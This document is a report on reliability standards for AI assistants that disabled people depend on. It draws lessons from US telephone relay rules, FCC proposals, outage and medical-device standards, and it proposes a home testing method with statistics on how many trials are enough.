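Regulators have already had to decide how reliable a service must be when disabled people depend on it. The most detailed example is the US telecommunications relay service, which lets people with hearing or speech disabilities use the telephone. In its oldest form, the caller types on a text telephone (TTY), and an operator reads the words aloud to the other person and types back the reply. In speech-to-speech relay, a trained operator repeats the words of someone whose speech is hard to understand. In video relay, an interpreter translates between sign language and speech.

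### Functional equivalence

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires relay services to provide communication that is "functionally equivalent" to an ordinary voice call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, must make these services available "to the extent possible and in the most efficient manner", according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025).

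This principle compares relay with the telephone service everyone else has. Similarly, an assistant that switches off a bedroom light would be compared with a wall switch, not with how well the assistant works for other customers. A wall switch works nearly every time, so an assistant that fails once in a hundred requests would fall well short.

Equivalence doesn't account for how much each person loses when a service fails, though. When the telephone network fails for everyone, relay users get the same service as other people, but someone who can walk next door for help loses much less than someone who can't.

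### Answering 85% of calls within ten seconds

The main measure of relay service is how fast operators answer. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require relay centres to answer 85% of calls within ten seconds, except during network failure. Putting the caller on hold does not count as answering. Calls that people abandon are included in the calculation, so a centre can't improve its score by making callers wait until they hang up.

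The rule sets no limit on how long the other 15% wait. A centre that takes 1,000 calls a day could leave 150 callers waiting for an hour and still comply. The delayed calls could also all come at the same time of day. If 10% of calls arrive between midnight and six, a centre could answer all of those late and still score 90% by answering every other call on time. People who are alone at night could then wait for hours every night without the centre missing its target.

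Video relay providers must answer 80% of calls within 120 seconds, measured over a month. If calls arrive evenly, a provider could miss the time limit on every call for six days of a 30-day month and still comply. A centre measured daily could miss its limit on every call for at most 3.6 hours a day. A shorter measurement period limits how long a provider can give poor service and still meet the standard.

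The exemption for network failure is fair to relay centres, which can't repair a telephone company's cable. But it excludes the hours when callers are worst off, and an outage lasts just as long for them whoever caused it. A centre could be unreachable for half a day and still comply by answering the remaining calls promptly.

### What the other relay rules measure

The same regulation covers opening hours, equipment and how operators handle calls:

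| Rule | What it measures | How a provider could comply and still fail a caller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTY, speech-to-speech and video relay must run 24 hours a day | Whether the service is open | It is open at 3 a.m. but has too few operators |
| Centres need backup equipment and emergency power equivalent to a normal telephone exchange's | Whether the centre can keep running | The power fails in the caller's home |
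| Centres must have enough capacity that at most 1% of calls fail to get through in the busiest hour | Capacity for the expected number of calls | A disaster brings far more calls than expected |
| Operators may not refuse calls or limit their length | Whether the caller gets an operator | The operator can't understand the caller |
| Operators must relay every word unless the user asks for a summary | Whether the message stays intact | The operator types at the minimum speed, 60 words a minute, and falls behind the speaker |

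Internet text relay and captioned telephone services are exempt from the 24-hour rule. In November 2025, the FCC proposed ending this exemption because it no longer matches what providers do or what users expect. The exemption was still in the regulation in June 2026.

The rule on relaying every word is relevant to the speech devices and content filters discussed earlier. If Joyce Esser had made her joke through a relay operator, the operator would have had to say it aloud. Operators generally may not disclose what callers say or keep a record of it after the call, so nobody could have reviewed the joke the next day and banned her. The regulation treats the words as the caller's own, except that it allows for laws against using the telephone for illegal purposes.

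Relay services attract fraud, and the FCC worries that people without disabilities use them to hide their identity. It responds mainly by checking who users are rather than what they say. Providers of video relay and internet captions can serve new users for up to two weeks while an identity check is pending. An AI voice company could likewise keep an account working during an investigation.

The regulation also says contracts must require a relay provider that is being replaced to hand over customers' profiles in a usable form at least 60 days before it stops service. Speech-to-speech users can keep a list of names and numbers with their provider, and the old provider must transfer this list too. By comparison, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

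### Removing an old fallback

In November 2025, the FCC proposed to stop requiring states to offer TTY relay, mainly because use had fallen. Interstate TTY relay fell from about 30 million minutes in 2002 to 6.4 million in 2010, and the forecast for 2025–26 was about 658,000. Most people have moved to internet services or to real-time text, which sends each letter as the user types it. Telephone companies are also replacing the copper lines that many TTYs use.

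Cost is another reason. The Tennessee Public Utility Commission (2025) reported that bids from the only two national providers far exceeded the state's legal spending limit, and it considered winding down its programme by April 2026.

Some objected to the proposal on behalf of people without broadband or a mobile signal, who could not fall back on an internet service. The FCC agrees that these people should not be left without a way to telephone, and suggests approving a temporary national TTY provider to serve states that drop the service. Disability groups have also urged regulators to plan the move to internet services, in a 2024 white paper that the Accessibility Advocacy Organizations, a group that includes TDIforAccess, published with relay administrators and Gallaudet University.

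Emergency calls are a particular problem because, as the FCC acknowledges, not every internet relay system can yet send a mobile caller's location to the emergency services. The ADA National Network's *What requirements apply to a public entity's emergency telephone services* explains that American emergency call centres must accept TTY calls directly rather than through a relay service. Ending mandatory relay would not change that duty, but callers would still need a working phone line to call directly.

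Minutes of use are a poor guide to how many people would lose out. A total of 658,000 interstate minutes a year would represent about 180 users if each made ten minutes of calls a day, but about 5,500 if each made ten minutes a month. The FCC asked commenters how many users there are, where they live and whether they have reliable broadband, which it would need to know to judge who has a fallback.

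The FCC also cites Missouri, which ended a captioned telephone service that worked without the internet. Five of the service's six users successfully moved to an internet version. The FCC treats this as evidence that the replacement works, but it does not say what happened to the sixth user. If that person had no other way to follow a telephone call, the 83% success rate would not show that they had lost telephone service completely.

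The FCC gave more weight to users' alternatives when it considered speech-to-speech relay. People use the service for under 400,000 minutes a year, less than TTY relay, but they have few other services to turn to, so the FCC did not propose ending the requirement to provide it. A lack of alternatives is a better reason to keep a service than the number of minutes people use it.

Carriers are also retiring copper lines. Law360's *AT&T Asks To Cut Copper-Based VoIP Service In 20 States* reports that AT&T has asked to end services that rely on copper in parts of 20 states. Under a March 2026 order, the FCC no longer issues public notices when carriers retire copper lines, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026). Carriers must still post their own notices. A TTY user who misses the notice might first learn of the change when their equipment stops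 working.

A smaller change shows a safer way to remove an old option. TTY relay centres used to support two text formats, Baudot and the much rarer ASCII. In November 2024, the FCC gave providers a temporary waiver that let them stop supporting ASCII. One of the two providers reported that nobody had asked for it back. Most users who still had ASCII could switch to Baudot by changing a setting on the same device. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an order from August, then dropped the ASCII requirement and left the rules on answering speed, opening hours and backup power unchanged.

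This trial removal was easy to reverse and gave users time to complain. AI companies could test removing an old model or feature in the same way, but a lack of complaints would be weaker evidence if the people affected had lost their only way to complain.

### Standards for automatic captions

Software increasingly does the telephone captioning that human operators used to do. According to *Updates to Telecommunications Relay Services & Accessibility Frameworks Promise Significant Changes*, a 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley Rein, the FCC continues to approve captioning providers that use no human operators. The FCC says automatic telephone captions approach, and in some cases exceed, the accuracy of captions made with human help. They also cost much less and give callers more privacy.

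The FCC requires internet captioned telephones to let users turn on captions in one step. It also requires television captions to be accurate, in time with the speech, complete and properly placed, but it sets no minimum percentage for accuracy.

The FCC has been slow to set performance measures for relay services. In 2016 and 2017, it asked whether it should adopt them for video relay and internet captions. Its January proposal, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), addresses quality measures for internet text relay, which can now also run without an operator, and proposes adding captions to video relay.

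A standard for call captions would need to limit delay and how long captions can drop out, as well as set a level of accuracy. Captions that are 98% accurate still get about 30 words wrong in a ten-minute call of 1,500 words, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether those words were important. Even perfect captions, if they arrive ten seconds late, make it hard to answer a question before the other person hangs up.

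The FCC has asked whether captions built into ordinary phones should meet the standards for relay services, such as reporting outages, having backup systems and filing yearly complaint reports. It also asked whether the phone's maker or the communications provider should be responsible for meeting them, and whether it has the legal power to impose them. Similar questions apply to the standards that general-purpose AI assistants should meet for disabled users.

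### Telling customers about outages

Australia requires telephone companies to tell customers about major outages and keep them updated, which the American rule on answering speed does not cover. It adopted this requirement after the 2023 Optus outage, in the Telecommunications (Customer Communications for Outages) Industry Standard 2024. An unplanned outage generally counts as major if it affects at least 100,000 services and is likely to last more than an hour. The rules now also cover smaller outages in regional and remote areas.

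The standard requires companies to give people information they can use to find another way to get help, but it doesn't require networks to fail less often. Unlike the American answering target, this duty applies during a network failure.

A company could still follow the rules without reaching a particular person. For example, an email or website notice would not have reached Marayke Jonkers while she was in bed without a connection. The thresholds are also based on the number of services affected rather than the consequences, so a fault that leaves one paralysed woman unable to call for help could be far too small to count as major.

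Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, offers Priority Assistance to people with certain life-threatening medical conditions. It aims to repair their fixed telephone service within 24 hours in urban and rural areas and 48 hours in remote ones. A day without a telephone could still be dangerous for them, and a person who cannot move may not qualify if their condition isn't life-threatening.

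### Essential performance and home use

Medical device standards start from how a function's failure would affect the patient. IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, uses the term "essential performance" for a clinical function whose loss, or decline beyond set limits, would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer identifies these functions, sets the limits and considers what happens when a single part fails. A ventilator's essential performance includes delivering air, but probably not saving a graph of last week's breathing.

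For a bedside assistant, calling for help could count as an essential function, unlike playing podcasts. A developer could then treat a lost internet connection as a single fault and check whether the call for help still works.

The concept is limited for users with no fallback because the manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable, and because it covers harm but not lost independence. A failure that leaves a man under a bright light all night might not count as an unacceptable risk, even though he has no other way to turn it off.

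In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Design Considerations for Devices Intended for Home Use*. The guidance advises manufacturers to consider users' physical, sensory and mental abilities, the conditions in their homes, and what happens in a power cut. It is not binding, but it addresses the risk that a device which works in a hospital can fail in a home with no nurse or backup power.

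Most AI assistants fall outside medical device rules because their makers do not sell them for a medical purpose. American regulations have a device category for systems that let patients control their surroundings, such as by adjusting the room temperature, answering a telephone or sounding an alarm for help. A smart speaker can do all of these, but the category covers only devices "intended for medical purposes". Even devices in the category generally don't need FDA clearance before sale, so putting a speaker in it would not guarantee that anyone had tested the speaker for a user with no fallback.

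### What the European Accessibility Act requires

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers specific products and services, including computers, smartphones, telephone services, consumer banking and online shops. It can cover an AI assistant that is part of a listed product or service, such as a phone's operating system or a bank's customer service, but it does not list AI assistants as a separate category. Whether it covers a stand-alone chatbot or smart speaker is less clear and may depend on what the product does.

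The Act requires the products and services it covers to be accessible. For instance, a covered product that takes spoken commands must offer an alternative to speech, and one that shows information on a screen must also make it available through another sense. Exceptions include changes that would impose a disproportionate burden on the company.

The Act doesn't set a general minimum for an assistant's success rate, uptime or repair time, so a banking assistant that works with a screen reader could still be offline every Sunday.

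### Should general-purpose assistants have these duties?

Companies have a reasonable argument against being held to relay standards. They sell assistants to the general public and can't know every task customers will depend on them for. Backup systems and round-the-clock support could raise prices for everyone. A company might also respond by blocking calls for help or telling disabled people not to rely on its product. Some users would then lose a service that works most of the time and have nothing to replace it.

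Relay providers also get paid for meeting their standards. Telephone companies contribute to a national fund, and states support their own programmes. A video relay provider that answers too few calls in time can have payments withheld. Assistant makers receive no such funding, so a law that copied only the duties would require them to meet the standards at their own expense.

The opposing argument is that much of this reliance is foreseeable. The American Foundation for the Blind survey found that disabled people used voice assistants for a wider range of tasks than others did. Even without knowing about Todd Neva, a company can expect some people who can't reach a telephone to ask a smart speaker to make a call.

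Companies also promote their products for these uses. Amazon advertises Eye Gaze on Alexa, a feature that lets people with speech or mobility disabilities operate a tablet with their eyes. In a filing that the FCC cites, the wireless industry's trade association pointed to Apple's Live Speech, which reads typed words aloud, and to a Samsung assistant that can recreate a user's voice. After presenting such features to a regulator as progress on accessibility, the industry would find it hard to argue that disabled people's dependence on them could not have been foreseen.

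A company's duties have to cover foreseeable uses as well as advertised ones. Otherwise, a company could avoid them by saying nothing about accessibility, and disabled customers would find it harder to learn which products they can use. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, require courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. But the rules compensate people only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, and would do little for someone who spent the night unable to turn off a light.

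The case for minimum standards is strongest when a general-purpose product replaces a regulated service. The FCC has asked whether captions on ordinary phones might make a separate captioning service unnecessary. If it ended the service for that reason, users would lose the protection of its rules on outages, complaints and backup systems unless those rules also applied to the phones. Residents would face the same problem if a state stopped funding speech devices because they could use an AI app.

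Some duties can be more demanding than others. Any large assistant company could report outages promptly, give early notice before withdrawing a feature and say which functions work offline, without knowing which of its customers are disabled. Backup systems and guaranteed repair times cost more. They make most sense for functions such as calling for help, when a company promotes those functions to people who can't make the call themselves or a government relies on them in place of an older service. The relay fund is one way to pay for these protections, spreading the cost across everyone who uses the network.

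## Designing the test

A minimum standard for AI assistants would need a test of whether a product meets it for a particular person. Two recent benchmarks cover disabled people, but they leave out most of what such a test would have to measure.

### What AccessEval and Omni-Life measure

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested whether language models give worse answers when a question mentions a disability. The study used GPT-4o to write 234 neutral questions and 2,106 matching ones that each name one of nine types of disability. For example, a question about how parents can support their children's education at home becomes one about children with vision impairments. Answers from 21 models were scored on sentiment and on social perception, meaning how favourably an answer presents people. Another language model judged the answers' factual accuracy and general quality.

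In 48% of the pairs about speech impairment and 42% of those about limited mobility, the version that mentioned the disability had a quality score at least 5% lower. One model suggested wheelchair accommodations for blind people and text-to-speech software for deaf people. The percentages probably overstate the problem, because some scores would drop by chance and Panda and colleagues do not subtract the pairs in which the disability version scored higher.

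*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch and listen continuously and must decide when to speak. In 290 of its 400 videos, somebody needs help at least once, and in the other 110 the assistant should stay silent. The best of 12 systems handled 13 of the 290 videos (4.48%) completely correctly, while four people who took the same test averaged 53%. The system that gave correct, timely help most often did so at 20% of the 555 moments that called for it, but it also spoke in every video that required silence.

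Hong and colleagues sorted the failures into five categories, which can overlap:

| Failure | Share of completed sessions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing the moment, answering late or speaking when nobody needs help | 69% | Commenting as someone starts to build a toy car, then missing a part that goes on wrongly |
| Unusable output | 23% | A bare timestamp instead of a warning about a leaking roof |
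| Relevant speech that does not give the help required | 10% | Advice to lift a man who has fallen, with no mention of calling for help |
| Losing track over time | 5% | A count of 12 cups when there are three |
| Misreading the scene | 3% | A description of a choking child as eating and smiling |

*Omni-Life* treats late help as a failure, which few tests do. One system reported that a lift door had opened, but the report came 2.4 seconds too late to be useful.

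Neither benchmark tests what happens when a service goes down. In *Omni-Life*, 126 of 4,800 sessions failed to run properly, all on four of the 12 systems. Hong and colleagues count these as failures in the main scores but do not measure how long a user would have waited for the assistant to return. In *AccessEval*, a refusal gets the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10, whether or not the user has another way to get the answer. *Omni-Life* has no separate category for refusals. The benchmarks also don't test extended use, since *AccessEval* consists of single questions and *Omni-Life* of fixed recordings.

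### The Resilience Stress Test

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test, which measures how well people keep performing when an AI system's help gets worse. A person's function at any moment is their performance then, divided by their performance before the failure. A value of 1 means they have lost nothing, and Liu treats anything above 1 as no loss. Then

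deepest drop = 1 − lowest function

average loss = average of (1 − function) over the period

retained function = 1 − average loss

Suppose a woman's assistant is down for 9 hours of a day, handles half of her usual requests for the next 3 hours and works normally for the other 12. Her deepest drop is 1, and

average loss = (9 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 24 ≈ 0.44

so her retained function is 0.56. Over a week that was otherwise normal, the same failure would give a retained function of 0.94, so a tester has to state the period. As with availability, the tester should also calculate it separately for each essential task and report the longest gap.

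Liu tried out the measure on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total:

| Task | Participants | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 100 | When the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, good moves fell from 70% to 21%, then recovered to 33%; retained function was 0.39 |
| Judging art | 244 | Wrong advice reduced correct answers from 51% to 34% |
| Dermatology | 223 | Wrong advice reduced correct answers from 51% to 44% |
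| Trip planning | 258 | People did worse on complex trips, but mostly because they had done worse before seeing any advice |
| Logical reasoning | 249 | A tutorial helped people judge their own performance but did not protect them from wrong advice |

In the art study, people who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance both when the AI works and when it fails, so that an interface does not score well merely by discouraging people from using the AI.

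All five studies involved decisions that participants could make by themselves, and the AI failed by giving bad advice, not by becoming unavailable. For single decisions, Liu compares a person's answer before the AI's advice with their final answer. A user with no fallback may have no first answer. For example, a blind woman may not know the dose on a medicine packet until an app reads it to her, and a man who wants his bed raised isn't making a judgement that the AI could change.

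Liu's method for longer failures, which tracks performance over time, suits these users better. It allows the baseline to be either unaided performance or stable performance before the failure. Retained function is divided by the baseline, and unaided performance would be zero for someone who can't do the task alone, so the baseline has to be what the person could do while the assistant was working. The tester should also report that baseline, because the ratio alone can hide poor performance. If an assistant normally places only half of a woman's calls and places 28% on a bad day, her retained function is again 0.56.

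### A test in seven steps

The following test is for one person using one assistant at home:

1. List the essential tasks with the user.
2. Record the fallbacks and the longest tolerable gap for each task.
3. Test through the user's own input device.
4. Repeat the tasks over several weeks of ordinary use.
5. Cut the network, delay replies and trigger refusals while a helper stands by.
6. Record the time to restoration after each failure.
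7. Retest after each model update.

The first step is necessary because the same product can be reliable for one person and not for another. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people using identical software can encounter the same fault at very different rates, depending on what they ask of it.

Usage logs are a good start for the list, but they omit tasks the user has given up on. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an AI agent to operate Windows programs for three weeks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. But some participants had stopped trying some kinds of task after repeated failures, and some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rate covers only what they were still willing to attempt. The tester should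 ask what the user no longer asks the assistant to do, and what they would need in an emergency.

For a paralysed man whose carer goes home at eleven and lives ten minutes away, the result of the first two steps might look like this:

| Essential task | Fallback while the carer is there | Fallback at night | Longest tolerable gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call for help | Letter board | Buzzer that rings her phone | 2 minutes |
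| Raise the bed | The carer does it | Buzzer, then a ten-minute wait | 30 minutes |
| Turn off the light | The carer does it | Buzzer, then a ten-minute wait | 1 hour |
| Order a repeat prescription | The carer telephones | None until morning | 2 days |

The man chooses the limits himself, with a clinician's advice where his breathing or skin is at risk. His prescription can wait, so having no way to order it at night does him no harm. The other three tasks depend on the buzzer at night, so a flat battery would remove every fallback at once. The tester should try the buzzer late one evening, when the carer's phone may be on silent.

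### Ordinary use and deliberate failures

Testing through the user's own device matters because an agent can do well with a mouse and keyboard but badly with anything else. Kodandaram and colleagues cite the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) as evidence that agents perform worse under assistive-technology conditions. An eye tracker that works when someone is sitting up at a desk may also lose track of their eyes when they lie down, so the test should include use in bed at night.

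During the weeks of ordinary use, the tester records every attempt at an essential task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a record of repeated trials needs, including the task, the software versions, the settings, the outcome and the point at which a human takes over. For a home test, the record should also include the time of day, the person's position and who else was there. Pass^k, the share of tasks that succeed in all k tries, suits tasks that have to work the first time.

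Deliberate failures, such as unplugging a router, show how long a person takes to recover from a lost connection but not how often the connection fails. Zhao makes a similar distinction between testing that looks for faults and testing that estimates how often they will cause trouble in normal use. In a classic study of nine IBM products, about a third of the known faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use, so counting faults would give a poor estimate of reliability. In the earlier formula for expected harm, ordinary use provides an estimate of p and the deliberate failures provide an estimate of T.

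The tester can delay replies by five seconds, thirty seconds and two minutes to find out when the user can tell a slow assistant from a stalled one. The tester can also replace the assistant's reply with a scripted refusal to see how the user recovers, which the paired test described earlier does not measure.

The helper stays nearby but does nothing until the person signals or the agreed limit is reached. The signal can't depend on the assistant, so the person might close their eyes for three seconds. If the person knows exactly when the failure will come, the test can't show whether they would notice it. They could instead agree to certain hours within a two-week period, without knowing which days the tester will choose.

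When recording time to restoration, the tester should count only recoveries the person could have managed alone. If the helper has to step in after 30 minutes, the tester should record "more than 30 minutes", because entering 30 would make the average too short. It is simpler to report how often the person recovered within the limit, such as five times out of eight.

Zhao points out that a change to the service can invalidate earlier evidence, but nobody could repeat all this after every model update. Kodandaram and colleagues used a method that takes less work. They recorded their participants' commands once and later ran them on four other models, starting from a fresh copy of the program each time. A developer could run recorded commands from consenting users on every new version before releasing it, and arrange a home session for anyone whose results got worse. A replay can't show how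 a person would respond to a new question or a reworded confirmation, so an update that changes the conversation also needs a live test.

### How many trials are enough

A few weeks without a failure are weaker evidence than they seem. If each trial fails with probability p, and trials are independent, then

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

If each trial has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI, where a model that gives no harmful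 answers to 520 prompts could still have a true rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

To show that an assistant fails to place a call less than once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs about 30,000 tries without a failure. If one try fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. Making 30,000 tries takes about two years at 40 requests a day, or 82 years at one call a day. Eight weeks of successful daily calls would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 5%.

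Testing goes much faster with a loudspeaker that plays a recorded command every ten seconds, which can complete 30,000 trials in three and a half days. But those trials would all use one room, one network and one contact list, and Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. They would not have revealed Kristin Neva's switched-off phone. To show that fewer than one household in 100 has a lasting fault in its setup, a tester would need to check about 300 households and find no such faults.

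Developers can run fewer trials by concentrating on the inputs most likely to fail. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school maths problems with changing names and numbers. In one type of problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues sampled the troublesome inputs more often and then corrected for the oversampling, which cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. For speech, developers might similarly test a user's quietest commands most heavily.

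The method needs some observed failures to show where they cluster, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and problems that produced too few. It also does not predict outages. The laboratory is therefore the place to estimate very low failure rates, while the home test is better for finding lasting faults and measuring recovery.

### Simulated users

Developers could save a lot of money if a language model could replace disabled people in tests. Chen (*Telling Is Not Seeing*, 2026) tested this by giving models personas, such as "You have low vision", and comparing their answers with those of real people. Among 56 readers with low vision, copying each person's eye-chart score predicted the smallest print they could read at least as well as any persona did.

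Chen also told 14 models that their eyesight was 20/940, a level of blur at which people can only guess what a photograph shows. The models still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly. Personas also removed differences between groups. In one study, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers. Every persona chose two lines.

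Changing the model's input worked much better. When Chen blurred the photographs, all 14 models lost accuracy, and seven lost about as much as people did. This suggests that testers should simulate the conditions of use rather than the person. They can blur a medicine label, play recordings of impaired speech, insert wrong selections at the rate a particular user makes them, or drop the connection halfway through a command.

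Some evidence supports using models in place of people. In *Focus Where It Counts* (2026), four people with low vision picked the most important objects in 120 images, and their choices agreed well with a model's (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, the four worked from a description by GPT-5 and a list of candidate objects, which may have nudged them towards the model's choices.

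Other researchers who build simulations limit what they claim for them. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a tool that predicts how demanding people will find a task, is meant for refining designs before a study with real participants. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) lets designers inspect their assumptions about neurodivergent users and cites research in which simulating a disability led people to think less of disabled people's abilities. Using non-disabled volunteers raises a similar problem. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that many studies relied on their own authors, students or developers, often in place of the intended users.

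Simulation can't provide the table of essential tasks, because only the user can supply some of the details. For example, only a bedbound user can say how long he can tolerate having the light on. Simulation also can't show whether he notices a failed call or can still work the buzzer when he is tired.

### Tests with one participant

Researchers in health and education have long had methods for drawing conclusions from studying one person. In a single-case experiment, they change something in planned phases and measure the result repeatedly in each phase. According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016), professional guidelines call for demonstrating the effect at least three times, so that it is less likely to be a coincidence. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery,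 Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) recommends such experiments for early tests of health technology.

*Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) explains how to randomise a test on one person. Suppose a helper cuts a man's internet connection in eight weekly sessions, and in four of them, chosen at random, his speaker can recognise a few commands offline. There are 70 ways to choose four sessions out of eight. If his four fastest times for turning off the light all come from the sessions with offline commands, the probability of that result would be 1 in 70, or 1.4%, if the commands made no difference. This would be good evidence that the offline commands help him, but not that they would help anyone else.

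These designs can work with people who don't speak. *Reading intervention for students with intellectual disabilities without functional speech* describes a study of 40 students who need AAC, with randomly staggered starting dates and assessments over 18 months. Staggered starts are useful when people can't unlearn what they have practised. For this reason, *Generative Constraint*, a paper on music teaching, points out that switching a method on and off is a poor test of learning. The same problem would arise with a user who has spent weeks learning which abbreviations a new model expands correctly.

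### Cost, small numbers, privacy and risk

The test is expensive. Kodandaram and colleagues compared only five models, partly because each had to run all 1,258 commands and people had to check the results. If 20 participants each have eight two-hour sessions, the helpers alone need 320 hours. A large company could easily afford that, but a small one might have to test calls for help first and podcasts later. Several companies could also share a panel of participants. Participants should be paid, since testing takes their time and often their carers' time.

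A panel of 20 people is too small to estimate how common a problem is, but it can reveal common barriers, even in a product with millions of users. If a barrier affects one user in ten, a panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one person who meets it, and a panel of five has a 41% chance. Small groups can also produce plenty of data. For *Morae* (2025), four blind or low-vision people gave AI agents 638 different requests in a week. Rare barriers are harder to find. If a problem affects one user in 50, a panel of 20 has only a 33% chance of including somebody who has it. The panel should therefore include people who give commands in different ways and who differ in what they can do without the assistant. Companies will still need a way for other users to report problems.

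Privacy is a more serious problem. Kodandaram and colleagues' logs included screenshots from participants' own computers. A home test would also record the hours when someone is alone and unable to call for help, which a burglar could exploit. Removing names may not protect a person whose combination of disability, equipment and town is unique.

Most of this information can stay in the user's home. To calculate time to restoration, the tester needs to know the task, the time and the outcome, but rarely what the user said. The company can receive the results for each task without the user's daily schedule. The user should also be able to pause the recording and delete entries. Pausing leaves gaps in the data, but a user who can't pause may avoid sensitive tasks altogether, and the tester would learn even less about those tasks.

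Deliberately disconnecting someone's assistant can also cause harm, so the tester should never interfere with a ventilator or any other equipment that keeps the person alive. Nor should the tester interrupt a task if the person can't safely go without it for as long as the helper needs to step in. When testing calls for help, the tester should keep a second, working line open throughout, and the helper can check that the test call reaches the carer's phone. *Effectiveness of Using Mental Health Mobile Apps as Digital Antidepressants* argues that single-case designs are safer than group trials for vulnerable participants, because researchers check on each person more often and can make changes if somebody gets worse.

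Some people will reasonably refuse to have their assistant switched off, even with a helper in the room. The tester can instead leave it running and ask them to call the carer, turn off the light and raise the bed without using the assistant.
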